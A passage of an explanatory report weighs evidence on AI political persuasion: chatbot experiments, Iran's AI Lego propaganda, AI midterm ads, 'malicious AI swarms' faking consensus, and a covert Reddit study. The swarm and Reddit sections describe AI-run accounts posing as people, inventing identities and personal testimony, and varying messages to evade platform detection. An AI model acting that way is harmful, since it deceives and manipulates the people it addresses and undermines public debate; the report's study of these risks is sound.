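Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In August 2025, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college tuition, while others discussed the subject with one of four models. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. However, participants had much more exposure to the chatbots, which wrote a median of 614 words. Most people need more than two minutes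 to read that much, and participants also spent time replying. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

These figures also look large beside the others because they count people who moved from opposition or indifference to support, even if they moved only one step on a five-point scale. In November 2025, newer models had effects of 11.8 points (xAI's Grok 4) to 18.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) on the same kind of measure.

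### From agreeing to acting

Getting someone to act may require something different from changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments in which models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talked with 14,779 British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

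Telling the model to use information was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the model could mix all the strategies. Conditions that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

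Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had already supported it. So a message can be politically useful without persuading anyone. If the goose meme circulates only among residents who already hate the toll, it may persuade no one, but it might still get some of them to vote. None of the meme experiments measured this effect on turnout.

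### Strong effects on few people

The formats compare roughly as follows, though the scales differ.

| Format | Effect in experiments | What it takes from the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Political meme | No average shift between left and right (Galipeau); some influence on specific judgements (Brace and Wolfe) | A glance |
| Single AI-written message | 2.5 to 4 points (Argyle and colleagues); about 7 points (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | A minute or so of reading |
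| AI conversation | Nearly 4 points on US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues); about 10 points on policy issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*); 12 to 19 points in the share agreeing (Chen and colleagues) | Six to nine minutes of reading and typing |

A conversation has the largest effect on each person but takes the most time and effort, which limits how many people it reaches. In the earlier illustration, the goose meme moved the city's average opinion by 0.4 points. To match that, a conversation with a 10-point effect would need to reach 4% of adults. In a city with 500,000 adults, 20,000 people would have to spend nine minutes discussing a bridge toll with a chatbot. If only one in 200 adults agreed to, the average effect would be 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 points, an eighth of the meme's effect. The meme's figure is invented, and a real meme may have no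 effect. But a meme takes only a second to read, so it could reach enough people to change average opinion more than conversations do, even with a much smaller effect on each person.

The people who agree to talk are also unlikely to be typical. Many will already care about the toll and have a firm opinion, which leaves fewer people to persuade. However, getting people to start a conversation may be harder than keeping them in it. Participants in the British experiments could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. People who choose to ask a chatbot for advice have already started the conversation.

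*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of getting people to take part. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat, because it was hard to bring large numbers of people into the conversations. More persuasive models or a cheap way of starting conversations would reduce the cost per voter.

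### Why a feed is not a survey

Even a short message will usually change opinion less in a feed than in a survey, because people in a feed may skip it or read it while distracted, and its effect may fade before they vote. Suppose a platform displays a 200-word post against the toll to 1,000 residents. In a survey, all 1,000 would read it, and their average opinion might move by 7 points. In a feed, perhaps one in ten reads it to the end, so the average moves by only 0.7 points. If distraction halves the effect on those readers, 0.35 points remain. If 40% of that lasts until the vote a month later, the final effect is 0.14 points, a fiftieth of the survey result.

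Only the 7 points and the 40% resemble measured values, and the 40% comes from conversations, whose effects may last longer than those of posts. The other fractions are guesses, but because they are multiplied together, several modest obstacles can remove most of an effect. Argyle and colleagues also warn that the effects they found might be smaller where people are more distracted when they see the messages.

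Bengio and colleagues add that changing one's beliefs, or being wrong, has greater consequences in real life than in an experiment. A resident who turns against the toll may have to argue with her husband about it. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. The petition experiments partly reduce this problem because participants had to give a real name and email address to sign, but they were still taking a paid survey.

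Surveys can understate influence as well. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded. Someone who reads an AI-written comment in a feed may take it for a neighbour's honest opinion. Most experiments also test a single exposure, while a campaign can target the same people for months. Testing AI messages in people's ordinary feeds could settle much of this, but doing so without consent raises ethical problems, as a covert experiment on Reddit showed.

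### Do small effects matter?

A small shift in opinion can change the result of a close vote. Suppose 200,000 people vote on the toll, and without the goose meme it would pass by 50.3% to 49.7%, a margin of 1,200 votes. If the meme's 0.4-point effect on opinion carried over fully to votes, 800 people would switch sides. Each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin would change by 1,600 and the toll would fail. Repetition might add to the effect, because people tend to believe statements they have encountered before. A campaign can also combine memes that get attention with arguments that persuade.

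But this requires the 0.4-point shift to occur outside the laboratory, last until the vote and not be offset by the other side. The toll's supporters can use AI too. If their heron meme moves opinion by 0.3 points in the other direction, the net shift falls to 0.1 points and the toll passes. Repeating a message also takes more of a resident's attention, since five posts need five places in her feed, and the fifth probably changes her opinion less than the first. In both sets of British experiments, the researchers name getting people's attention or engagement as the main obstacle to real-world influence, rather than the quality of the arguments. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in practice or works better than human-made content.

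AI memes and arguments seem less likely to change minds in national elections, where voters constantly hear from both sides and many are loyal to a party, than in a local vote on an unfamiliar question. The ballot-measure results suggest that opinions change more easily in these local votes, and if only one side campaigns, no opposing campaign offsets its effect.

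## What did AI memes achieve in the 2026 Iran war and the US midterms?

AI memes reached huge audiences during the 2026 Iran war, and US political advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads before the midterm elections that November. Nobody knows whether either changed many opinions or votes, because no published study made the comparison needed to find out. Arguments about their influence usually rely on view counts, polls or election results, all of which have other explanations.

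### Who made the Lego videos?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 March, a Tehran outlet called Explosive Media began posting AI-generated videos in English, in which Lego-style figures act out the war to rap music. Lego was not involved. The outlet had started in June 2025 with one-minute videos in Farsi, according to *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign influence operations. Those earlier videos had human presenters and few viewers.

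In the BBC's *We spoke to the man making viral Lego-style AI videos for Iran*, a team representative calling himself Mr Explosive says the team has fewer than ten people and chose Lego because it is "a world language". NDTV reports that they combine AI with digital editing and need about 24 hours to make a two-minute clip. IranWire reports that they were releasing at least two videos a week.

The videos draw on American grievances. In one, Donald Trump falls through a whirlwind of the "Epstein files", the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Another shows George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, under a policeman's boot while the lyrics present Iran as standing up for everyone the American system has wronged. Other clips show Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, controlling Trump like a puppet or drinking blood. The Greek newspaper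 To Vima describes the memes as often antisemitic, while Mr Explosive told the BBC that they were anti-Zionist. Some videos also contain false claims, such as one that shows Iranian forces capturing a US airman whom American special forces had rescued, according to US officials.

Explosive Media calls itself independent, but RRM Canada considers it likely that the outlet has links to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the country's Supreme National Security Council. RRM Canada's assessment rests on one man, who presented more than twenty of the Farsi videos. A collaborator whom Explosive Media's Instagram account credited on a Lego video in March strongly resembles him. That collaborator worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential campaign, and in June 2025 he appeared on Jalili's Telegram account and told subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media.

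Mr Explosive gave more direct evidence when, after first denying that he worked for the government, he admitted to the BBC that it was a "customer". He had said in earlier messages that officials commissioned several projects from the group. He also said he was using "journalist internet" granted by the government when nearly everyone else in Iran was offline. Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS argues in McNeil (2026), *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, that anyone in Iran with the bandwidth to make and upload such videos must be cooperating with the regime, officially or unofficially.

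It seems safe to conclude that the government bought work from the group and let the group go online. It is less clear whether officials ordered or approved particular Lego videos. The group still denies state control. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) describes an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in which Mr Explosive said the group earned money from music sales and licensing. He also claimed that a member of the US military was giving the group part of his monthly pay. The state also made its own Lego-style videos. The Jerusalem Post describes one with the apparent watermark of Revayat-e Fath, a state-run institute.

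### How embassies and journalists spread the memes

Iranian and Russian state media helped spread the first Lego video within 12 hours of its release. RRM Canada concludes that state media mattered little afterwards, because only about 4 million of the 83 million views it counted in March came from accounts located in Russia or Iran. But this count would miss the accounts of Iranian embassies, which presumably appear as located in their host countries. RRM Canada's breakdown by platform covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but it also leaves out X, where the embassies were most active.

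*Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) compared the activity of about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian embassies and officials in the first 50 days of the war with the 50 days before it. Posts rose from about 10,500 to 40,000, views from 55 million to 896 million, and likes from 660,000 to 22 million. The accounts posted nearly four times as often, and their average post got almost nine times as many likes. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) also found that embassies and consulates were posting more than four times as often as before the war.

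Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone can't explain such large gains. That is plausible, but they don't compare Iran's embassies with those of other countries at war, so it is hard to say how much the new style added. It is also hard to say how much AI added to the style. The most viewed post, with 24.1 million views, was an AI video from the embassy in Tajikistan in which Jesus slaps Trump into a pit of fire. Yet the embassy in Zimbabwe got 6.9 million views by writing "We've lost the keys" after Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz. The embassy in South Africa posted another popular AI video, of Trump singing "Blockade, blockade", but a German creator had made it.

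News organisations gave the Lego videos more publicity. GB News, a British broadcaster, put one on TikTok with a caption calling it Iranian propaganda, and it still drew many views. Most reports didn't show whole videos, but Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026) points out that the reports usually repeated their main themes. American protesters in the anti-Trump "No Kings" movement also used the clips to mock the president, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Tajemní tvůrci Lego propagandy z Íránu*, though they didn't necessarily support Iran.

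### Where the view counts come from

Most of the very large figures cited for Iran's AI propaganda don't measure the Lego videos. The largest comes from *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies online extremism and disinformation. It counted views of all posts about the war, whether or not they used AI, from 41 accounts in two coordinated networks on X. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets. The larger network's most viewed post simply named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

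Iranian and Russian diplomats shared some of these posts, but ISD found no further evidence that a state was behind either network. RRM Canada cites ISD's experts for an estimate that "Iran's broader AI-driven operations" drew over a billion views in the war's first month. If these are the same billion views, RRM Canada has attributed networks to Iran that ISD could not tie to it, and has described posts as AI-driven that may not have used AI.

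Cyabra, a company that looks for fake accounts, reports another figure, 145 million views, in *The AI Propaganda War* (2026). That figure is for a campaign that used fabricated battlefield footage in the first week of the war, when Explosive Media had barely begun posting in English.

| Views | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 83 million | RRM Canada | Explosive Media's Lego videos in March |
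| 200 million | RRM Canada | Estimated number of people who saw at least one of them in March |
| 145 million | Cyabra | A campaign of fake accounts in the war's first week |
| 896 million | Sikora and Bodnar | All posts by about 150 Iranian embassy and official accounts on X over 50 days |
| Over 1 billion | ISD | War posts by two pro-Iran networks on X over one month |

Even the 83 million figure is ambiguous, because RRM Canada calls it both a number of users and a number of views. If it means views, and the average viewer watched four videos, only about 21 million people saw them. The estimate of 200 million is meant to account for views that went uncounted because platforms often removed the videos, but the report doesn't explain how the analysts arrived at it.

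Sikora and Bodnar's figure of 76 million shares also looks doubtful. It is more than three times the number of likes they report, although the most shared post had 46,000 shares and the most liked had 216,000 likes. The total may include shares of other people's posts that the embassies reposted.

### The White House's memes

The White House also posted memes about the war. On 5 March its X account published a video that mixed war footage with Superman, Iron Man's Tony Stark and other film and television characters. The Trump administration released another video that combined missile strikes with the video game *Call of Duty*, and later deleted it. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, posted a cheat code for unlimited ammunition in *Grand Theft Auto* above footage of airstrikes. The technology news site 404 Media (2026) describes all three posts in an article comparing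 the two governments' propaganda.

It is unclear how many of these memes used generative AI. *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* (Combs, 2026) gives the White House's *Call of Duty* video as an example of AI-generated content, while 404 Media describes it as game footage. Kelsey Atherton, an editor at the Center for International Policy, told 404 Media that another White House video, based on the game *Wii Sports*, was not made with AI. A video editor with some film clips could have made much of this material years ago.

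Both governments' memes turned a war that killed thousands of people into entertainment, for different audiences. Explosive Media's English videos addressed people outside Iran, especially Americans. The White House also addressed Americans, but Atherton says its videos keep existing supporters together, like in-jokes in a group chat. Iranians would have struggled to see American memes anyway because of the internet blackout.

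404 Media argues that Iran's videos resonated with Americans and the administration's did not. Combs writes that Explosive Media's videos got significantly more shares and engagement. Neither gives figures for the White House. Engagement may also be a poor measure of how well the White House memes worked, since an in-joke can keep supporters loyal without spreading beyond them.

### What happened when YouTube removed the channel

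YouTube terminated Explosive Media's channel in the spring, but reports disagree about when. A spokesman told AFP that the suspension dated from 27 March (*YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump*, 2026). Combs reported on 10 April that the group had just announced the removal, and Small Wars Journal dates it to 12 April. The group said YouTube had taken the channel down "again", so there may have been two removals, the first on 27 March and the second around 10 April. YouTube has not confirmed this.

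The stated reasons for the removal also conflict. Explosive Media said that YouTube had objected to "violent content". YouTube told reporters that the channel had broken its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, but did not elaborate. The National notes that these rules range from misleading thumbnails and comment spam to unauthorised use of other people's content and financial scams. Neither stated reason was the use of AI to make the videos. In Small Wars Journal, Lawrence Cline suggests that the US government may have quietly encouraged the removal, but he offers no evidence.

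According to Combs, Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on 9 April and then restored it. AFP instead mentions US media reports that Instagram had taken the account down, and says another account in the group's name was active on 15 April. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not respond to AFP's questions.

The videos remained available on X, TikTok and Telegram throughout. They also stayed on YouTube because other people kept posting them there, and AFP judged that the suspension had done little to limit their reach. RRM Canada found a growing number of copycats making similar videos. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* reports that Explosive Media was still releasing new videos months later, some of which threatened named Americans.

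The removal may still have reduced the group's audience. Subscribers lost their usual way of finding the videos, and YouTube could no longer recommend the channel. Nobody has published the view counts needed to measure that loss, which would have to cover all copies before and after the removal.

An account rule, as defined earlier, would not have caught the channel, because people ran it. A content rule would have covered the videos wherever they appeared. But YouTube would have had to find every copy its users posted, and also remove the other side's AI-made jokes about the war.

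### Did the videos turn Americans against the war?

Explosive Media's videos may have gone viral partly because so many people already disliked the war. Early in the war, when Explosive Media had been posting in English for only a few weeks, 404 Media cited a Pew poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict. The article also lists other reasons for discontent, including fuel prices, a falling stock market and the lack of a clear goal. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of how Iranian narratives spread on the social network Bluesky, describes Americans as already divided over the conflict.

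Disapproving of how Trump handled the war is also different from opposing it. Someone who wanted heavier bombing could have given the same answer.

A poll from the first week of March would make a better baseline, because the war had begun but the English Lego videos had not yet appeared. Even if opposition rose afterwards, American casualties and fuel prices could have caused the rise. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not isolate the videos' effect either, because ranking systems did not show the videos to people at random.

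National polls are too imprecise to detect an effect of the likely size. If one in ten American adults, about 27 million people, saw a Lego video, and it turned 2% of them from supporters of the war into opponents, more than 500,000 people would have changed sides. National opposition would rise by only 0.2 percentage points (10% × 2%), while a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Even the assumed audience is generous if RRM Canada's figure of 83 million counts views worldwide.

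A few observers have nonetheless declared the campaign a success. NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* says the Lego videos show how a state with limited resources can "win the propaganda war". Its evidence is that the videos circulated widely and Westerners praised them. Sikora and Bodnar go further, writing that Iran's messaging helped internet users forget or ignore the country's human rights abuses. But they have no survey of those users, who could laugh at an embassy's joke about Trump and still think Iran's government is brutal.

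The BBC found one example that comes closer to persuasion. An American TikTok influencer told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate" and had revealed that the rescue of the US airman was really a mission to seize uranium. She seems to have believed the claim, but she may have been inclined to believe it already, and one example doesn't show how many other people believed it.

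Iran's meme campaign may have affected officials more than the public. Small Wars Journal mentions reports that the US embassies in Bahrain, Indonesia and Azerbaijan urged the State Department to do more to counter Iran's messaging. If those reports are right, the memes worried some American diplomats, whether or not they persuaded anyone in those countries.

### AI advertising in the midterms

American campaigns used some of the same methods in the midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of AI-made ads. Dale Leal (2026), *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports 164 ads and about $80 million in spending by early September. Rahmanan (2026), *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, gives an October count of 220 ads and more than $137 million, which includes ads that AI had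 only enhanced. After the election, NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* put total spending at $187 million or more, over 90% of it supporting Republicans.

AI-made ads accounted for less than 2% of spending on political advertising in the campaign, which AdImpact, a company that tracks media spending, estimated at more than $10 billion. Spending is also a poor measure of views, because a cheap video can spread widely online while an expensive television ad may go unwatched.

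Many of the ads borrowed the absurdity of memes:

- Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, released an ad in which his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hides with other left-wing politicians in a Trojan horse. A banner on the horse reads "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM".
- In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders. The ad used remarks that Talarico had really made but put them in an invented scene. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared after 20 seconds.
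- Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared in a social media video as Batman, with the incumbent, Karen Bass, as the Joker.

Strategists from both parties told NHPR that AI ads had made little difference. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought many were too absurd and that true stories told by real people worked better. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, could not remember any AI ads from the campaign, though he thought they were useful for reinforcing a message. A Texas voter remembered thinking the ads were obviously fake but had forgotten what was in them.

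These are informed opinions, but people are not good at noticing what has influenced them. A voter can forget an ad and keep the impression it left, much as participants in Brace and Wolfe's experiments seemed to take a simple "gist" from a meme. The public's fears are no better as evidence. In a survey that NHPR cites, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, but the survey did not measure whether they had.

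### Why losing candidates don't prove that the ads failed

Paxton and Pratt both lost, as did many other Republicans supported by AI ads. But a candidate who lost by 47% to 53% might have lost by 46% to 54% without the ads. Campaigns that are already behind may also be more willing to try something outrageous. And because nearly all the AI ads supported Republicans, anything that hurt Republicans in general would make the ads look ineffective.

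Paxton's races show that election results can be a misleading measure of whether AI ads work. During the Republican primary, an ad supporting him used AI to show his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary but lost to Talarico in November, so judging AI ads by results would mean concluding that they worked in the first race but no longer worked in the second.

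Ordinary political ads don't change many votes individually either. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Northwestern University, told Rahmanan that in experiments a single ad shifts vote choice by an average of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points. He also found no relationship between the emotions an ad provokes and how well it changes minds. So an outrageous AI ad may be no more persuasive than a dull one, although it could bring in donations or news coverage. If AI ads had the same effect as ordinary ones, strategists watching the results would hardly notice it.

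To find out, a campaign and researchers could randomly divide voters who watch streaming television into three groups. The first would see an AI-made ad, the second a conventional ad with the same message, and the third an ad unrelated to politics. After the election, the researchers would ask everyone how they had voted and check public records for turnout. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether the AI ad changed turnout or vote choice, and comparing the first and second would show whether using AI made any difference.

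The study would need about 80,000 people in each group to detect a 0.7-point effect reliably. In an even race between two candidates, individual votes have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference between two groups of that size is √(50²/80,000 + 50²/80,000) = 0.25 points. The difference between an AI-made ad and a conventional one is probably smaller than 0.7 points, so detecting it would require even more people. Few campaigns would withhold their ads from so many voters in a close race.

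### Artificial and open about it

Most viewers could tell that a plastic Trump or a Trojan horse full of Democrats was artificial, and they usually knew or could guess which side had made it. The Iranian embassies and the American candidates posted under their own names. Explosive Media hid its members' identities and its dealings with the government, but was always open about its support for Iran.

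This openness may make propaganda less persuasive, since people can discount a message when they know who wants them to believe it. But it also makes the propaganda harder to counter. In *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*, Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, argues that the usual defences suit covert operations and deceptive uses of AI. Exposing the source achieves little when an embassy posts jokes under its own name, and viewers don't need a label to see that a Lego video is AI-made.

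## Can AI-run accounts create a false impression of public agreement?

AI-run accounts can cheaply make an opinion look more popular than it is. Whether readers then adopt the opinion is much less certain, because no published experiment appears to have tested this with a crowd of AI-run accounts. A comment that seems to come from a neighbour gives readers no hint of which side is behind it, unlike the Lego videos or the midterm ads.

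### What an AI swarm would do

The most detailed account of the danger is by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in the journal Science. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. If the opponent of the bridge toll ran one, it might work like this:

- *Lasting identities and memory.* A "retired bus driver" and a "night nurse" keep their names and remember what they have posted.
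- *Shared goals, varied messages.* Both oppose the toll, but the driver complains about pensioners' budgets and the nurse about getting home at 6 a.m.
- *Adaptation in real time.* If the nurse's story gets more replies, other accounts start mentioning shift work.
- *Little human oversight.* The toll's opponent sets the goal and doesn't approve each post.
- *Several platforms.* The nurse also turns up in a neighbourhood Facebook group and a local Reddit forum.

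Older botnets repeated the same messages on schedules that people set by hand, mainly to make ranking systems treat a topic as popular. Platforms catch them by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Thirty accounts that all post "Scrap the toll!" within a minute are easier to find than thirty that post different complaints over a fortnight.

Schroeder and colleagues' argument about opinion runs as follows:

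1. The accounts join communities that have little to do with one another and express the same view in each community's own style.
2. They like one another's posts, which makes the view look widely supported.
3. Readers see agreement among people who seem to have nothing in common, and take it for the majority opinion.
4. Readers move towards that opinion, because people follow their peers more than they follow evidence.
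5. Some readers repeat it, adding real voices to the invented ones.

The first three steps produce a synthetic consensus, a false impression that many independent people agree. A crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge separately. If thirty strangers each conclude that the toll is unfair, that is some evidence against it, but thirty accounts with one operator provide only the operator's opinion.

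### How thirty comments make a majority

Suppose 100 residents comment on a news story about a proposal to scrap the toll, and 40 of them support the proposal. Thirty AI-run accounts then add supporting comments:

*visible support = (40 + 30) / (100 + 30) = 70 / 130 ≈ 54%*

A minority view now looks like a majority view, though no one has changed their mind. If we count the operator as one more resident, real support is 41 out of 101, or about 41%.

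If a share *p* of *N* real comments is in favour, creating a false majority in favour takes more than *N* × (1 − 2*p*) invented comments. In a thread of 100 real comments with 40% in favour, that means 21 invented comments. In a national argument with 100,000 comments and the same split, it means more than 20,000. A false majority therefore takes the fewest invented comments in small forums, where the fewest people will see it.

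Visible support has risen by 14 percentage points. If readers shift their own opinion by a tenth of any change in what their neighbours seem to think, their average support rises by 1.4 points. The one-tenth figure is invented, and the size of the effect depends entirely on it. Readers may give the thread little weight because they know that angry people comment more than contented ones.

### Do readers follow apparent agreement?

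Schroeder and colleagues are careful about most of their argument. They call the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward coordinated posting. They present only narrower developments as already happening: deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, laboratory experiments in which language models changed deep-seated beliefs, and a pro-Kremlin network that seems designed to get its articles into AI training data. None of these is a swarm by their own definition. They are less careful about the fourth step, that people follow their peers more than evidence, which they state as fact without citing any test of it.

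People do sometimes conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, some participants went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines. But that group was unanimous and in the same room as the participant, whereas a reader of the toll thread sees strangers split 54 to 46 and isn't accountable to any of them.

An experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) is closer to the online case. Participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about a subject such as immigration or inflation, saw three other people's ratings and explanations, and then rated it again. In the treatment group, one of the three people was replaced by a bot that always gave the correct rating and an explanation tailored to the participant. Such bots can make a group's beliefs more accurate, so an AI participant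 can influence people who are comparing answers. However, the bot gave an explanation as well as a rating, and everyone saw three responses, so the experiment can't show whether seeing more people agree would have persuaded participants.

Researchers still consider the question open. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) calls for studies of when coordinated AI participation becomes influential, and lists perceived consensus among the outcomes to measure. It also recommends treating each property of a swarm as a matter of degree, since real campaigns may have some properties and not others.

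A simple experiment could test the fourth step. Two groups would read the same ten comments about the toll. Above the comments, one group would read that 40% of commenters want to scrap it, and the other that 54% do. Participants would then estimate support in the whole city and give their own opinion. Because the arguments are identical, any difference between the groups would come from the stated percentage. If individual opinions typically lie about 30 points from the average, detecting a 1.4-point effect reliably would take about 7,200 people per group.

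### The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016

The best study of fake accounts in a real election is about a campaign that people ran by hand. During the 2016 US presidential race, the Internet Research Agency, which is closely linked to the Russian government, operated Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts of every account those users followed. The survey asked them about policies and candidates in April and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted.

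Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their feeds. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. (Schroeder and colleagues incorrectly describe this as 1% of users seeing 70% of the posts.) Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

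Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. The estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. That interval rules out a large effect, but not one that could matter in a close state such as Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states too to win the election.

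The study also did not randomly assign who saw the posts, and the researchers knew only which posts appeared in people's feeds, not which ones they read. They examined posts on one platform and could not study images and videos more generally, so the study would have missed any effects of Russian memes on Facebook or Instagram.

Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of the weak result to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could reduce. They add that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, so votes are not the only measure of success. But Eady and colleagues' findings suggest two other obstacles that cheaper writing wouldn't remove. A few committed partisans accounted for most of the exposure, and ordinary political news far outnumbered the Russian posts. Most exposures also came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, so the operation relied on real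 users to spread its messages.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-run accounts on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts joined discussions on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award its author a "delta".

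The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system chose each comment:

1. It skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods. A *generic* reply used only the post. A *personalised* reply also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from past activity. A *community-aligned* reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
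3. It generated 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of typically about 15 minutes.

The team reported that personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic comments 17% and community-aligned comments 9%, compared with 3% for comments by people. The difference between personalised and generic comments could easily be due to chance, which is consistent with the small benefits of tailoring found in the survey experiments.

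The comparison with people is unreliable. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped those later deleted, leaving 478. Perhaps posters who found the replies annoying were more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the success rate. Deletion alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though. Even if none of the deleted posts had earned a delta, the personalised comments would have succeeded about 8% of the time (0.18 × 478 / 1,061, assuming deletions were spread evenly).

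A bigger problem is that the team did not randomly assign posts to AI or human replies. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote one hasty sentence, while every AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, add that the study did not control for trolls, other bots or the forum's reward system. Some of the accounts that awarded deltas may have been run by AI. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

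Many of the accounts also had invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from a supposed survivor of statutory rape, a domestic violence shelter worker and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. The accounts therefore used false testimony as well as arguments, so the results can't show which persuaded people.

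The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, about one per thread, so readers almost never saw several of the accounts agreeing. The experiment therefore tested lone debaters, not synthetic consensus. The posters had also asked for opposing arguments, which makes them easier to engage than people scrolling past a post. The experiment does suggest that AI-run accounts can pass as people in a busy forum. The team said that users never raised suspicions about its comments, although Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

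The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The forum's users had not consented to take part, and the accounts broke its rules by posting AI-written comments. The instructions given to the model for profiling users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had damaged the forum because its members could no longer trust that they were debating with people.

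The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject's importance justified it, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee's advice was not binding. The principal investigator received a formal warning, Reddit said it was considering legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

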